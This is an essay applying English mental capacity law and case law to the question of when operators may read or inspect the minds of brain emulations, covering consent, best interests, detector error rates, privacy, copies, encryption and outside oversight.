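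An emulation's objection to research should be final, as it nearly always is for human participants. Its objection to an inspection for its own welfare should carry almost as much weight, but the operator should sometimes be able to override it. A fault might cause both terrible pain and a terror of being examined, and a fast emulation could suffer for months while its operator waited a day. The Mental Capacity Act would let Derek's doctor take his blood despite his resistance, and the man in Kingston had to stay in a home he wanted to leave. An objecting emulation should get at least as much protection as they do. The operator should override its objection only if there are clear signs of serious harm, and only after he has tried again to explain and then convinced someone outside the laboratory that he should read anything.

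An emulation's acceptance should carry less weight than its objection. If the emulation understands roughly what the operator proposes, has shown that it can refuse, and nobody has altered its mood or opinions to obtain the answer, its acceptance is a good reason to think that the inspection will not frighten it. Acceptance might also settle a choice between two kinds of reading, or decide the matter when the case for inspection is already strong. But it does not justify an inspection by itself, just as a resident's willingness to hold out his arm does not justify taking his blood.

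## When would an inspection be in the emulation's own best interests?

If Joan cannot decide about a reading, capacity law allows her staff to go ahead only if it is in her best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define "best interests", but section 4 lists steps that anyone deciding for another person must take. According to the Act's explanatory notes, no factor on the list has priority over the others. The decision-maker weighs them all and reaches an objective view of what would be best for the person, which may differ from what she would have chosen.

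Under the first item on the list, nobody may decide what is best for someone merely from her age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. Joan's staff therefore could not reason that software has no privacy worth protecting. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They add that what is good for a digital mind can be very different from what is good for a human, so the staff should not assume that Joan's needs match their own either.

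Under section 4, the decision-maker must also consider "all the relevant circumstances", but the Act limits these to circumstances that the decision-maker is aware of and could reasonably regard as relevant. Staff who do not know what Joan is thinking therefore break no rule by deciding without reading her to find out.

### The checklist, applied to Joan

The decision-maker has to consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when, in case the decision can wait. For a human patient this is a forecast, but Joan's recovery depends partly on the staff, who may be able to repair the fault. If the engineers expect to repair it in four days, the staff should normally wait and then ask her. They should slow her to normal speed in the meantime, because four days in the laboratory would otherwise be more than a year for Joan.

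If the laboratory started up a backup saved before the fault and asked it instead, the answer would not settle the matter for the damaged Joan. The backup could decide for itself, but the damaged Joan has since had experiences that it lacks, and replacing her with the backup would erase those experiences.

The staff must also let Joan take part as fully as is reasonably practicable in both the decision and the reading itself, and help her to take part better. Even if she cannot weigh up whether to have a reading, she may be able to choose when it happens, who carries it out and whether somebody stays with her. The staff can also tell her what they found.

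Her past wishes are more complicated, because the volunteer whose brain the laboratory scanned may have left detailed written instructions, and these count as Joan's own only if she is the same person. Bostrom and Shulman think that emulation can amount to survival for the person emulated, much like waking from a coma. If so, the instructions are a written statement that Joan made while she had capacity, and under the notes to the Act such statements carry particular weight when they are well thought out. If she is a new person, the instructions are not hers, but they still matter, because section 4 also covers the beliefs and values that would probably influence her decision, and she started out with the volunteer's. Identity therefore matters much less here than it does to whether the volunteer could consent for her.

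Either way, the instructions carry less weight as time passes. After one year at 100 times normal speed, Joan would have lived a century since the volunteer wrote them. The volunteer also wrote them without knowing what it is like to be an emulation, and people who agree to a scan are probably more relaxed than most about being read. A specific instruction, such as permission to read pain but never memories of a marriage, would be more useful to the staff than a general one. If the volunteer is still alive, their opinion today is not one of Joan's past wishes, because the two have lived separate lives since the scan.

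The volunteer would be a sensible person to consult, though. Where practicable and appropriate, the decision-maker must take into account the views of anyone the person has named, anyone who cares for her or is interested in her welfare, and any attorney or deputy. For Joan, this might include the volunteer's family and other emulations she talks to. The staff would ask them what is best for Joan and what she would want. A relative's own curiosity about her thoughts would be irrelevant.

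According to the notes, people don't need to consult others about every day-to-day choice, such as whether to watch television. They must do so for significant decisions that are not urgent, including a series of minor decisions that together become significant. For example, checking Joan's pain every hour for a year would be significant, even though a single check might be minor.

An institution may also overestimate how well it consults. Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal clarifies test for personal welfare deputyship in Re HB* reports a 2026 case about a 22-year-old man who does not speak. His parents wanted to be appointed as his welfare deputies. A judge refused, finding that the parents and the public bodies already made decisions together successfully. The Court of Appeal allowed the parents' appeal because the evidence showed that they had repeatedly had to overcome institutional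 resistance. It thought that appointing them could help their son take part in decisions, because they understood his wishes best. Similarly, a laboratory that reports excellent cooperation with an emulation's friends should expect someone to ask the friends whether they agree.

### How far does her own view govern?

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James, a musician in his late sixties, had spent about seven months in critical care and had very limited awareness after a stroke. He still recognised his wife and son and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked the court to declare that doctors could withhold three harsh treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family believed he would want to fight on, as he had against cancer. The trial judge, Peter Jackson, refused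 the declaration. Mr James then deteriorated sharply, the Court of Appeal granted it, and he died on 31 December 2012.

The appeal judges had leaned towards asking what a reasonable or fully informed patient would want. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed. She held that whoever decides must try to see the choice as this particular patient would, so his actual wishes and values count, including unusual ones, but they don't automatically prevail. She wrote that "we cannot always have what we want" and accepted that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result on the new evidence.

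Jackson took up the question again in the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015). Mr B was 73 and had a badly infected foot. He refused an amputation, though he would probably die within days without it and might live for about three years if he had it. He had been mentally ill since his twenties and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, and Jackson found that he lacked capacity to decide. Jackson rejected the hospital's argument that the views of someone without capacity deserve less weight in principle. He held that there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little weight such a person's wishes may have, and that in some cases they will have none.

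The judge talked to Mr B in hospital for more than an hour. He concluded that Mr B's faith was part of who he was, and that imagining him without it made no more sense than imagining "an unmusical Mozart". Surgeons would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, his recovery would have needed his cooperation, and he would never have lived in his own home again. "There is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them", Jackson wrote. He ruled that the surgeons could not operate unless Mr B changed his mind. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity is not an off switch* welcomes the decision as a sign of the courts' progress in recognising the danger of treating capacity as a cliff edge.

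By analogy, Joan's dislike of being read would start with full weight however confused she was, but it would be easier to outweigh than Mr B's refusal. The staff could finish a reading without sedating her and would not need her cooperation afterwards, so most of the practical burdens that counted in his favour would be absent. The affront to her independence would remain. Jackson thought that losing what little control they have may be an even greater affront to disabled people than to others. This affront should be enough to rule out a reading with a small or speculative benefit, though perhaps not one that would probably lead to the end of severe pain.

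Suppose a fault has made Joan terrified of anyone looking inside her head. Jackson accepted that delusions can justify giving a wish less weight, so staff might want to discount her terror as a symptom. How long she has lived with it matters too. Mr B had been ill for about half a century, and at Joan's speed six months in the laboratory would be about as long for her. By then, a fault that the engineers regard as recent may be a settled part of her.

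### Whose interests does the reading serve?

The staff might read Joan's pain signals to relieve her. They might also inspect her to learn whether cheaper settings spoil their product, to collect data for the next emulation, or to check that she is not planning to attack their network. Of these reasons, only relieving her clearly counts under section 4. Her values can complicate this, because Lady Hale noted in *Aintree* that the factors a person would consider may include "altruistic sentiments and concern for others". If Joan cares deeply about science, she would weigh the chance to help it. But nearly everyone who volunteers for a brain scan probably cares about science, so an operator who relied on this could justify almost any experiment. The separate rules on research exist partly to prevent that.

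Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. One reason is that someone could imprison or mistreat a digital mind without anyone outside knowing, so they suggest that something like child protection services may be necessary. They also think that dangerous AIs may need close surveillance, and that rules may have to reach an AI's private thoughts, because it could create other minds inside its own and abuse them. An inspector might use the same tools for all of this, but looking for a mind's victims or its plans for a crime is not done for that mind's benefit.

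English courts have dealt with such mixed purposes in cases about people. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty and public protection post-AGNI* (2026) reports *ZZ (No. 2)*, about a man with several impairments who presents significant risks to other people. Staff supervise his movements, monitor his communications, control his relationships and severely restrict his use of technology. Judge Burrows, who had also decided AR's case, held that these arrangements deprive ZZ of his liberty, partly because a substantial proportion of the restrictions exist to protect the public and not solely to provide care and support. ZZ often cooperates, but he wants his own key and a more independent life, and the judge took his compliance as acceptance of reality rather than agreement.

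Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* reports that the same judge reached the opposite result for a 16-year-old autistic boy with a severe learning disability. At least three staff supervise BM continuously behind locked doors, and they had physically restrained him three times in three months. Burrows called the case finely balanced, but decided that this was an intensive package of disability support rather than confinement. The restrictions keep BM safe and help him enjoy his life, and he would need similar supervision anywhere. We cannot explain the different results by purpose alone, because BM regards the placement as home and ZZ wants more freedom. Still, the judge examined what each restriction was for, and did not decide the case only on the fact that carers imposed the restrictions.

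*ZZ* also raised the harder question of whether a deprivation of liberty that mainly protects the public can be justified, since any decision under the Act has to be in the person's own best interests. Judges in earlier cases have sometimes reasoned that stopping a man from harming people benefits him, because he might otherwise go to prison. This is sensible where prison is a real risk and the carers do not control whether he goes there. An emulation's operator could abuse the same reasoning by saying that reading its thoughts for signs of danger is good for it because he would otherwise have to delete it, even though the threat of deletion comes from him.

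Family courts have been stricter on at least one occasion. Solicitors Journal's *High Court refuses DoLS extension for young sexual offender on licence* describes a 2025 case in which a council worried that Jake, a 16-year-old, would abscond and reoffend after his release from custody, and wanted to go on restricting his liberty. The judge refused because there was not enough evidence that Jake himself would suffer significant harm without the order. His licence still imposed curfews and supervision, so the public kept some protection under rules made for that purpose. If emulations ever endanger people, society will need separate rules for monitoring them, with their own limits, and should not justify that monitoring as care.

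Under the Act, anyone deciding about life-sustaining treatment must also not be motivated by a wish to bring about the person's death. Running the computer keeps Joan alive, so by analogy a laboratory that wanted to save on electricity could not inspect her in the hope of finding enough misery to justify switching her off.

The staff could separate the parts of a mixed reading by asking what they would still do if only Joan stood to gain. They might still read her pain signals when she holds her head. They would probably not read them every hour, store the results for years or include her opinions of the laboratory, so those parts would need some other justification.

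### A reading must be able to change something

In *Aintree*, Lady Hale held that the court should ask whether giving a treatment is in the patient's best interests, not whether withholding it is, because giving it is what needs a lawful basis. Joan's staff should likewise start from not reading her and look for what she would gain from a reading, rather than assume it is harmless and look for a reason against it, as doctors sometimes do with tests.

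She gains nothing from the reading itself, so it serves her only if the result could change how the staff treat her. They can test this beforehand by writing down what they would do if it showed pain and what they would do if it didn't. The reading is useful if, for example, they would search her simulated body for a fault in the first case and test her eyesight in the second. It doesn't help her if they would do the same thing either way, whether because they already intend to give her the simulated equivalent of a painkiller based on how she behaves or because they have no means of helping her.

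This extends the Supreme Court's reasoning, since the case was about treatment, not tests. The Code of Practice allows doctors to withhold life-sustaining treatment that is "futile", which Lady Hale read as meaning ineffective or of no benefit to the patient. She refused to require a higher standard, so a treatment can be worthwhile even if it leaves the underlying disease untouched. By the same reasoning, a reading could be worthwhile without leading to a cure. If it showed that Joan was lonely, the staff could spend more time with her. Lady Hale also insisted on looking at a patient's welfare "in the widest sense, not just medical but social and psychological", which would include company.

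If any change were enough, the condition could become too easy to meet, because almost any discovery about Joan might alter something, even if only the tone of the next message. The possible change should therefore be important enough to her to justify how much the staff read. For example, learning that she prefers jazz would improve her evenings, but the staff could learn this without an inspection by playing her some.

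An operator might also argue for reading an emulation while it is well, to have a baseline in case it later falls ill. This can benefit the emulation, just as an old scan helps doctors interpret a new one. But a healthy emulation can usually decide for itself, so the operator should ask it, and if it agrees, he does not need section 4.

### One alarm is weak evidence

Even a useful reading will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that Joan's staff have a detector that recognises distress in her states, and that she is distressed during 2% of their checks. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it raises an alarm in 90% of the checks when she is distressed. Its specificity is 95%, so it stays silent in 95% of the checks when she is not. These figures are illustrative, since no such detector exists. Over 10,000 checks they give the following results.

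| | Joan is distressed | Joan is not distressed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 200 | 9,800 | – |
| One alarm | 180 | 490 | about 27% |
| A second, independent alarm | 162 | about 25 | about 87% |

Nearly three-quarters of the detector's alarms are false. Joan is calm in 9,800 of the 10,000 checks, so a small error rate on those produces more alarms than a high success rate on the 200 bad ones. If the staff checked her once an hour by her own clock, the 10,000 checks would take over a year of her life but only 100 hours in the laboratory. The staff would receive 670 alarms, almost seven per laboratory hour.

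A 27% chance that Joan is in distress is far too high to ignore, so a single alarm is a good reason to take steps that would do her little harm if it is false. The staff can slow her to normal speed, ask her how she feels, look at what she is doing and carry out a second check. But a single alarm isn't a good reason to change her mood, read her memories or pause her for days, because almost three times out of four the staff would be doing this to someone who was fine.

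After a second alarm the staff can be about 87% confident, but only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. Running the same detector again a minute later would probably repeat any mistake, for example if it confuses hard exercise with pain and Joan is still running upstairs. If half of the false alarms repeated, instead of one in twenty, two alarms would be right only about 40% of the time. A different kind of check, such as talking with Joan or examining her simulated body for damage, is more likely to be independent.

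Requiring a second alarm also raises the number of missed episodes of distress from 20 to 38 out of 200. When the pain could be extreme and the remedy is gentle and easy to reverse, the staff may reasonably act on less evidence.

They would do better still to check when something already suggests that Joan is unwell. If she is in real distress during 30% of the checks they make while she is holding her head, a single alarm at those times is right about 89% of the time, slightly more often than two independent alarms on an ordinary day. This supports the reading of the Code suggested earlier, that Derek's blood test is justified only because his behaviour changed. Most alarms from routine checks of contented emulations would be false, and each false alarm would invite a closer look at someone who did not need it.

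The real uncertainty would be greater than these figures suggest. To measure a detector's sensitivity, someone has to know when an emulation was distressed, and the heel-prick studies of newborns show how hard that is without a report from the subject. Engineers could test the detector on emulations that can describe their feelings, but they could not be sure that it worked equally well on a damaged one like Joan, the kind most likely to need it.

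### Should her will and preferences replace her best interests?

Many disability advocates object to deciding what is best for someone else. Their main legal source is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and protect her from conflicts of interest and undue influence. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace systems in which others decide for a person. If nobody can establish what she wants after significant efforts, the committee says decisions should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests.

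The convention is not part of domestic English law, but it has shaped the debate over the 2005 Act. *The Place of Wishes and Feelings in Best Interests Decisions* (Series, 2016) cites a 2014 discussion paper by Wayne Martin that reported an emerging consensus at consultation roundtables that the Act does not comply with the convention.

Mr B's case is some of the critics' best evidence, even though he won. His psychiatric expert thought by a very fine margin that surgeons should amputate, but admitted in evidence that he did not know and expected his colleagues to disagree widely. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B in court, also supported the operation against Mr B's wishes. A person with capacity could have refused the operation, but Mr B kept his foot only because the judge took a different view after meeting him.

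Ireland has gone some way towards the alternative. Under its 2015 Act, which came fully into operation in 2023, anyone who intervenes must give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's past and present will and preferences, rather than apply a best-interests standard. The Act provides for assistants who help someone decide and for co-decision-makers who decide jointly with her. But a court can still appoint a representative to decide for someone who cannot do so even with help, and anyone who intervenes must also act for the person's benefit. The Act therefore keeps the substitute decision-maker, but he must start from what the person wants and explain more if he departs from it.

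In 2015 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, suggested moving England in the same direction, so that a person's wishes would determine her best interests unless there was good reason to depart from them. Jackson replied in the Court of Protection that this would only replace one argument with another, about what counted as a good reason, and that courts could protect people by applying the Act properly as it stands. The Commission later recommended a milder change, to give wishes particular weight, but Parliament left that change out when it amended the Act in 2019.

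Another reply is that a person's will and preferences can conflict. Joan might want the pain to stop, have always valued medical help, and also scream whenever anyone proposes a reading. Someone still has to decide which of these to follow. Some minds may also have no will to interpret. An emulation at Emma's dreamlike stage has no settled values of its own and inherited none from any single volunteer, so anyone deciding for it would have little to consider besides its welfare.

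Simply following an emulation's preferences would also give operators an incentive to design emulations that like being inspected. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a digital mind's informed consent may be engineered, even if the mind is as capable as a human adult. The convention partly addresses this by requiring protection from undue influence, but someone must then judge whether the preference is the emulation's own.

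The Law Commission's proposal still seems a better model for emulations than section 4 as it stands. Section 4 lists factors without ranking them, which leaves a lot to whoever weighs them. For Mr B that was an independent judge, but an emulation may have only its operator, who owns the machine and wants the data. Jackson objected that people would end up arguing about whether there was a good reason to override the person. That may be a nuisance in a hospital where everyone is trying to help, but a laboratory operator who wants to read an emulation against its wishes ought to have to win that argument first.

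## What is the least restrictive way to check on an emulation?

Even if Joan's staff have established that she cannot decide about a reading and that finding out what is wrong would be in her best interests, they still have to choose a method. Under section 1(6) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, they must first consider whether they could achieve their purpose "as effectively" in a way that restricts her rights and freedom of action less.

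### What section 1(6) demands

Summaries of the Act often overstate this principle. Derby City Council says on its *Mental Capacity Act 2005* page that any action professionals take for someone without capacity must be the least restrictive option. The Act only requires them to consider whether a less restrictive option would work equally well. The Medical Protection Society is more careful, and tells doctors to look for the option that interferes least but adds that a patient's best interests sometimes require a different one.

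In *Re DD (No.4) (Sterilisation)*, Cobb (2015) had to choose between long-term contraception and sterilisation for DD, a woman with a learning disability. Another pregnancy would have endangered her life. Family Law's *Court of Protection Practice 2024* (2024) quotes his view that he had to consider the principle of less intervention but could still choose a more restrictive option. A contraceptive coil was reversible, but staff would have had to fit it, check it and eventually replace it, and DD wanted above all to be left alone. Mental Health Law Online's *The Mental Health Trust v DD* (2015) reports that the judge declared sterilisation lawful and in her best interests.

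The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires people to have "regard" to its code of practice. According to a government draft of a new code, this means they should know the code, follow it, and be able to give their reasons if they have not. If section 1(6) works in the same way, Joan's staff may choose a more intrusive method, but they must be able to explain why a milder one would not do.

The choice of method then depends largely on how the staff describe their purpose. Finding everything that is wrong with Joan requires a complete reading, but much less might be enough to find out whether her head hurts. The staff should therefore write down a narrow question before they compare methods, or the most intrusive one will always look best.

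A silent reading does not limit Joan's freedom of action, but section 1(6) also protects her "rights", and these include privacy. The conditions on restraint in section 6 would not apply, because the staff would neither use force nor restrict her movement. They should still follow one of those conditions, which is that the act must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. Otherwise they could read all of Joan's memories to learn why she had stopped playing the piano, if no milder method would work.

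### Seven methods

The table lists seven ways of checking on an emulation, roughly in order of how much the staff learn about it.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the emulation | What it is able and willing to tell | Anything it hides, cannot express or has not noticed |
| Watching its behaviour | Injury, agitation, changes of habit | Distress with no outward sign |
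| Summary measures of activity | Seizures, poor sleep, unusual arousal | Whether the arousal is pain, fear or excitement |
| A detector that reports only an alarm | That a pattern linked to distress is present | The cause, and any distress its designers did not foresee |
| Decoding one named state, such as pain | Whether the state is present, how strong it is and perhaps where | The cause, and every other state |
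| Reading the contents of thought | What the emulation is thinking about, including its worries | Feelings that it is not thinking about |
| A full-state read | Every stored value, including faults and forgotten memories | What the values mean, unless someone can interpret them |

A summary measure is like an EEG or the pulse readings that ward cameras take. The software adds up activity across a large region and discards the detail, so nobody can recover a thought from the total.

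An alarm's detector may examine very private states but report only "yes" or "no" to the staff. Bostrom and Shulman propose something similar for policing private computers. A digital mind would inspect everything, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. The same design could look for distress, though ordinary software would be better than a mind, because a mind that read Joan's memories would be one more person who had read them, even if only briefly.

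One "yes" or "no" reveals very little, but the answers accumulate. If the detector checked Joan once an hour by her own clock, a year of her life would produce 8,760 answers. The staff could compare them with her calendar and work out which visitors upset her. They should therefore receive only the alarms, and delete each one after dealing with it.

Decoding pain would be less certain than it sounds. Kellmeyer, in *‘Neurorights’*, points out that nobody has a widely accepted explanation of how subjective experience relates to brain processes. A pain decoder would only detect activity that engineers had linked to other emulations' reports of pain. A full-state read would not solve this problem, so a more intrusive method is not always more effective. When it is not, section 1(6) gives the staff no reason to use it.

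The table's order is only a rough guide to how much each method intrudes. If the staff watched Joan in her house for one laboratory week, they would see nearly two years of her life, including everything she did when she thought she was alone. A single check for pain would probably intrude much less. Analysis can also turn one method into another. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy just by thinking, if it could build an accurate model of their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. If the staff gave such an AI their recordings of Joan, they would in effect be reading her thoughts.

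### What would justify the next step

The staff need no evidence before they ask Joan how she is. To watch her at home, they need about as much reason as they would to put a camera in a care home bedroom. They should use a more intrusive method than these only if there is a specific sign of harm, the milder methods have left a question open, and the answer would change how they treat her. The more a method exposes, the more serious and likely the harm should be to justify it.

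Suppose the staff ask Joan where it hurts and she points to the same picture whatever they say. They look at her recent behaviour and find that she holds her head most often in the evening. The engineers then examine her simulated body, which they can do without reading her mind, and find no injury. Summary measures show that her brain is more active during these episodes, but it is also more active when she climbs the stairs.

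The staff are now justified in using an alarm, because she has an unexplained symptom that the milder methods have not resolved. They run the detector only while she is holding her head, when its alarms are most likely to be right, and it reports distress. This gives them a good reason to decode pain and nothing else. If she is in pain, the engineers will look for a fault in the pathways that carry it, and if she isn't, they will check her vision or look for whatever might be frightening her.

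If the decoder finds moderate pain on the left side of her head, with no matching signal from her simulated body, the fault is probably in the brain model itself. The staff should then stop reading and treat her, because they don't need to know her thoughts to give her a simulated painkiller or repair a faulty connection.

The case is harder if the decoder finds no pain and Joan is still in severe distress. She might be grieving for the volunteer's family, or believe that the staff intend to delete her. The staff should first try company, reassurance and simpler questions. Reading her thoughts would be reasonable only if all of this had failed, her distress was severe and lasting, and the remedy depended on something only she knew. Even then, the staff could limit the reading to her thoughts during the episodes and leave out her older memories.

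A full-state read requires the strongest evidence, such as signs that her mind is breaking down from a fault that nobody can locate. Even then, software could compare her wiring with the original scan and report only where they differed, so that no human would see her memories.

The staff do not have to try every milder method first. Section 1(6) requires them to consider whether a less restrictive method would work as well, and sometimes they will already know that it wouldn't. For example, doctors don't need to interview a patient who is having a seizure. But doctors skip steps in an emergency mainly because the patient is getting worse, and Joan's staff can slow or pause her while they think. A short pause restricts her freedom more than a reading does, but it intrudes less on her privacy. It also removes most of the urgency, so emergencies should justify skipping steps less often than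 they do in a hospital.

### Snapshots and copies

Taking blood hurts, and a scan means lying still in a noisy machine. These burdens weigh against testing a patient too often. A reading puts no such burden on an emulation, so privacy is nearly the only reason to limit how often staff read it.

The staff could also save a snapshot, a file that records every value in the emulation at one moment, and analyse it later without running it. If experience requires computation, as Bostrom and Shulman assume, the file has no experiences. Using a snapshot avoids creating anyone new, but the staff who read it learn as much about Joan as they would by reading her directly.

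One snapshot also has limited medical value, because it shows only the wiring and which neurons were active at that instant, while pain develops over time. The staff could take a rapid series of snapshots while Joan runs as usual, to see how the activity changes without running a second copy of her. They would have to analyze the snapshots quickly or slow her down, since three days of analysis in the laboratory would be 300 days of headaches for Joan.

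A stored snapshot also lasts longer than the reason for taking it. A snapshot saved to look for pain also contains Joan's memories, and someone with better decoding software could read them years later. Hospitals have a similar problem with leftover blood, which may reveal a patient's genes long after the diabetes test it was drawn for. The staff should save only the part of the brain they need and delete it when they have the answer. If Joan recovers and objects, deletion is about the only remedy they can offer her.

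Running a copy is a more serious step. The staff might want to try a painkiller on a duplicate of Joan before giving it to her. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. The duplicate would wake up in pain, with Joan's memories, believing that she was Joan. She would bear the risk of the test for Joan's benefit, so by analogy it would be research on the duplicate, even if it was care for Joan.

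The staff would then have to decide what to do with the duplicate. Bradley and Saad argue that routinely deleting Emma's copies wrongfully destroys many distinct persons. They also argue that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a wrong to another, so Joan's recovery would not settle what the staff owed to the duplicate.

Ten seconds of a deleted copy may be no worse than ten seconds that Joan lives through and forgets, but that is a weak reason to run the copy. Doctors do give patients sedatives that leave them with no memory of an unpleasant procedure, but they do this for the same patient's benefit, usually with her consent, and a pain that she forgets still hurt at the time. The comparison is stronger for a very short run in which the copy would feel nothing bad, but staff who need a copy to find out whether Joan is suffering cannot know beforehand that the copy won't suffer.

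### From reading to editing

A radiologist cannot change a patient's brain with a scanner, but an account that can read a program's memory can often write to it as well. A decoder that finds the values representing pain has also found the values someone would change to remove it.

In Bradley and Saad's story, inspecting a mind and changing it have become one process. When Emma's overseers identify a pattern of thought as a problem, the system automatically modifies her neural parameters to remove it. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think that whoever runs a simulated world and can adjust the minds in it has the obligations of a god.

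Joan's staff could misuse this power without malice. If an alarm sounds seven times an hour, the easiest way to silence it may be to change the value that triggers it. That might relieve Joan's pain, or it might only stop her brain from signalling pain that she still feels, and an operator who looks only at the alarm could not tell which had happened.

The tool that reads an emulation should not be able to change it. The machine that runs Joan could send data to a second computer over a one-way link, and only different staff, with separate passwords, could change her. Removing her pain would be a treatment and would need its own assessment of her best interests. The evidence that justified a reading would not be enough to justify treatment, because the reading might have been wrong.

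### Sandberg's proposal

Sandberg would prevent most of this by keeping operators out. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg proposes strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help.

Legal control of the hardware would fit capacity law well, because it would provide the rule that emulations now lack. If the computer were legally Joan's body, an operator who read it without her consent would be wronging her and would need a defence like the one in section 5.

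Encryption is different because no judge can make an exception to it. An encrypted simulation runs on scrambled data, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled values. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, describes how to modify a digital person's code so that she keeps control of her surroundings even if an enemy has a copy of that code. He accepts that this would take a great deal of computing power with current cryptography, but expects the amount to fall eventually.

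Chomanski doubts that laws or technology would protect emulations, because fallible people would have to set them up and enforce them. Encryption partly solves this problem, since once it is working it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. But Joan would still have to rely on whoever installed it, and any earlier unencrypted copy of her would remain readable.

Stronger encryption would be worse for Joan in her present state. The staff could not decode her pain or run a detector on her brain. If her house was also encrypted, they could not even see her holding her head. They could send her messages, but she could not answer clearly. They could not repair her either, because they could not find the broken connection. Bostrom and Shulman describe the same problem from the inspector's side, noting that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

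Sandberg's views conflict here. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his warning that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". It is hard to see how anyone could care for a damaged emulation that is perfectly sealed.

One way to reduce the conflict is to run the detector inside the encryption, next to the emulation, and have it send out only an alarm. Staff would then know that something was wrong but could not investigate further. Cryptographers can also split a key into parts so that using it requires, for example, any two of three people. Joan could have chosen her own key-holders while she was well, as people appoint attorneys, and told them what they were allowed to open.

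Both solutions weaken the encryption, because thieves can steal keys and governments can demand them. Neither helps an emulation that was too damaged from the start to choose anyone. An emulation should therefore not receive unbreakable encryption until it has shown that it can ask for help. After that, it should decide for itself whether to have it.

### Should mental privacy have any exceptions?

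Some people would object to every method beyond asking and watching. On their view, a person's mind is the one place where she can be sure nobody else is present, and even an exception for her own good would destroy that certainty. Human rights law gives them some support. The right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights has exceptions, but Article 9 lets states limit only how people manifest their religion or beliefs, not thought itself.

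They can also point out that exceptions tend to grow. An operator who is allowed to read an emulation in serious distress also decides what counts as serious distress, and he owns the machine. Even rare readings could do harm, because an emulation that knew about them might try not to think about anything that would worry the staff. Emma's makers usually hide their monitoring from her because they expect she would think differently if she knew.

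But a rule without exceptions would leave some suffering undetected. An emulation that could not speak or move might be in agony for a subjective century during one year in which its operator respected its privacy. If Scott Routley had answered in the scanner that he was in pain, his family would have wanted to know. Human minds have also been private because doctors could not look inside them, so nobody had to decide whether they should, and no rule like this was needed. Kellmeyer defines mental privacy partly by how hard a person's experiences are to reach from outside, and an emulation's would be easy to reach.

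Someone who rejects all exceptions to mental privacy can reasonably argue that staff who suspect an emulation is suffering should pause it, which would stop the suffering without anyone reading its mind. That may well be the better choice for a few hours. But the staff could not tell when it was safe to restart the emulation, so the pause could last forever. An emulation that was only tired or sad would then lose its whole future to protect its secrets. Most people would probably rather let a doctor know they had a headache than be paused indefinitely.

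Article 9 may not protect as much as this view requires. It covers thought, conscience and religion, which do not include sensations such as a headache. A rule could therefore forbid anyone to read an emulation's beliefs, memories and inner speech without its consent, but allow a detector to check for pain. Fear and grief would be hard to classify, because they usually involve thoughts about something. Kellmeyer's definition does not help draw the line, because it puts perceptions and emotions in the same private domain as thoughts.

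An absolute rule against reading an emulation is most convincing when the emulation has chosen it. Joan could have decided while she was well that nobody should ever read her, much as a patient can make an advance decision to refuse treatment. The staff would then have to accept her decision even if she later suffered for it. If she never had the chance to decide, nobody should assume that she would have preferred undiscovered pain to a detector that only raises an alarm.

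## Who should authorise an inspection, and who checks the inspector?

Joan's staff have so far made every decision about her themselves, including whether she can decide, what would be good for her and which method to use. English law allows this for everyday care. The nurse who takes Mr Hale's blood must reasonably believe that the test is in his best interests, but doesn't need approval from anyone outside the care home. But under section 4A of the Act, reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s4A*, confinement needs a court order or an authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS), apart from a narrow exception for emergencies.

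An inspection looks more like taking a blood test than locking someone in, so the closest analogy would leave the decision to the staff. But Parliament created the safeguards after a case in which conscientious professionals had complete control of a patient who could not speak, and no rule required them to justify it to anyone. Joan's position is much closer to that patient's than to Mr Hale's.

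### A hospital that meant well

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of H.L. v. the United Kingdom* (2004) concerns an autistic man who moved in with paid carers, Mr and Mrs E, in 1994 after more than 30 years in Bournewood Hospital. In July 1997 he became agitated at his day centre and began hitting his head. Staff could not reach his carers, so a doctor sedated him and he went back to the hospital. His psychiatrist, who had treated him for 20 years, considered detaining him under the Mental Health Act 1983 but decided she did not need to because he did not resist. He therefore had none of the protections given to patients detained under the Act.

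The hospital discouraged Mr and Mrs E from visiting, in case he expected to go home with them each time, and they did not see him until November. When they raised concerns, the psychiatrist told them that his admission had no time limit. The Court of Appeal then indicated that it would rule in his favour, and the hospital formally detained him the same day, which allowed his lawyers to ask for an outside review. Two independent psychiatrists reported on 27 November that his condition did not justify keeping him in hospital, and he went home eight days later.

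We cannot be sure that the report was the reason, because his own team had also decided that he was calm enough to leave. Nobody had been obliged to get a second opinion, but his carers had consulted an outside psychiatrist in August. That psychiatrist recommended that he stay for more assessment, so a second opinion does not always favour the patient.

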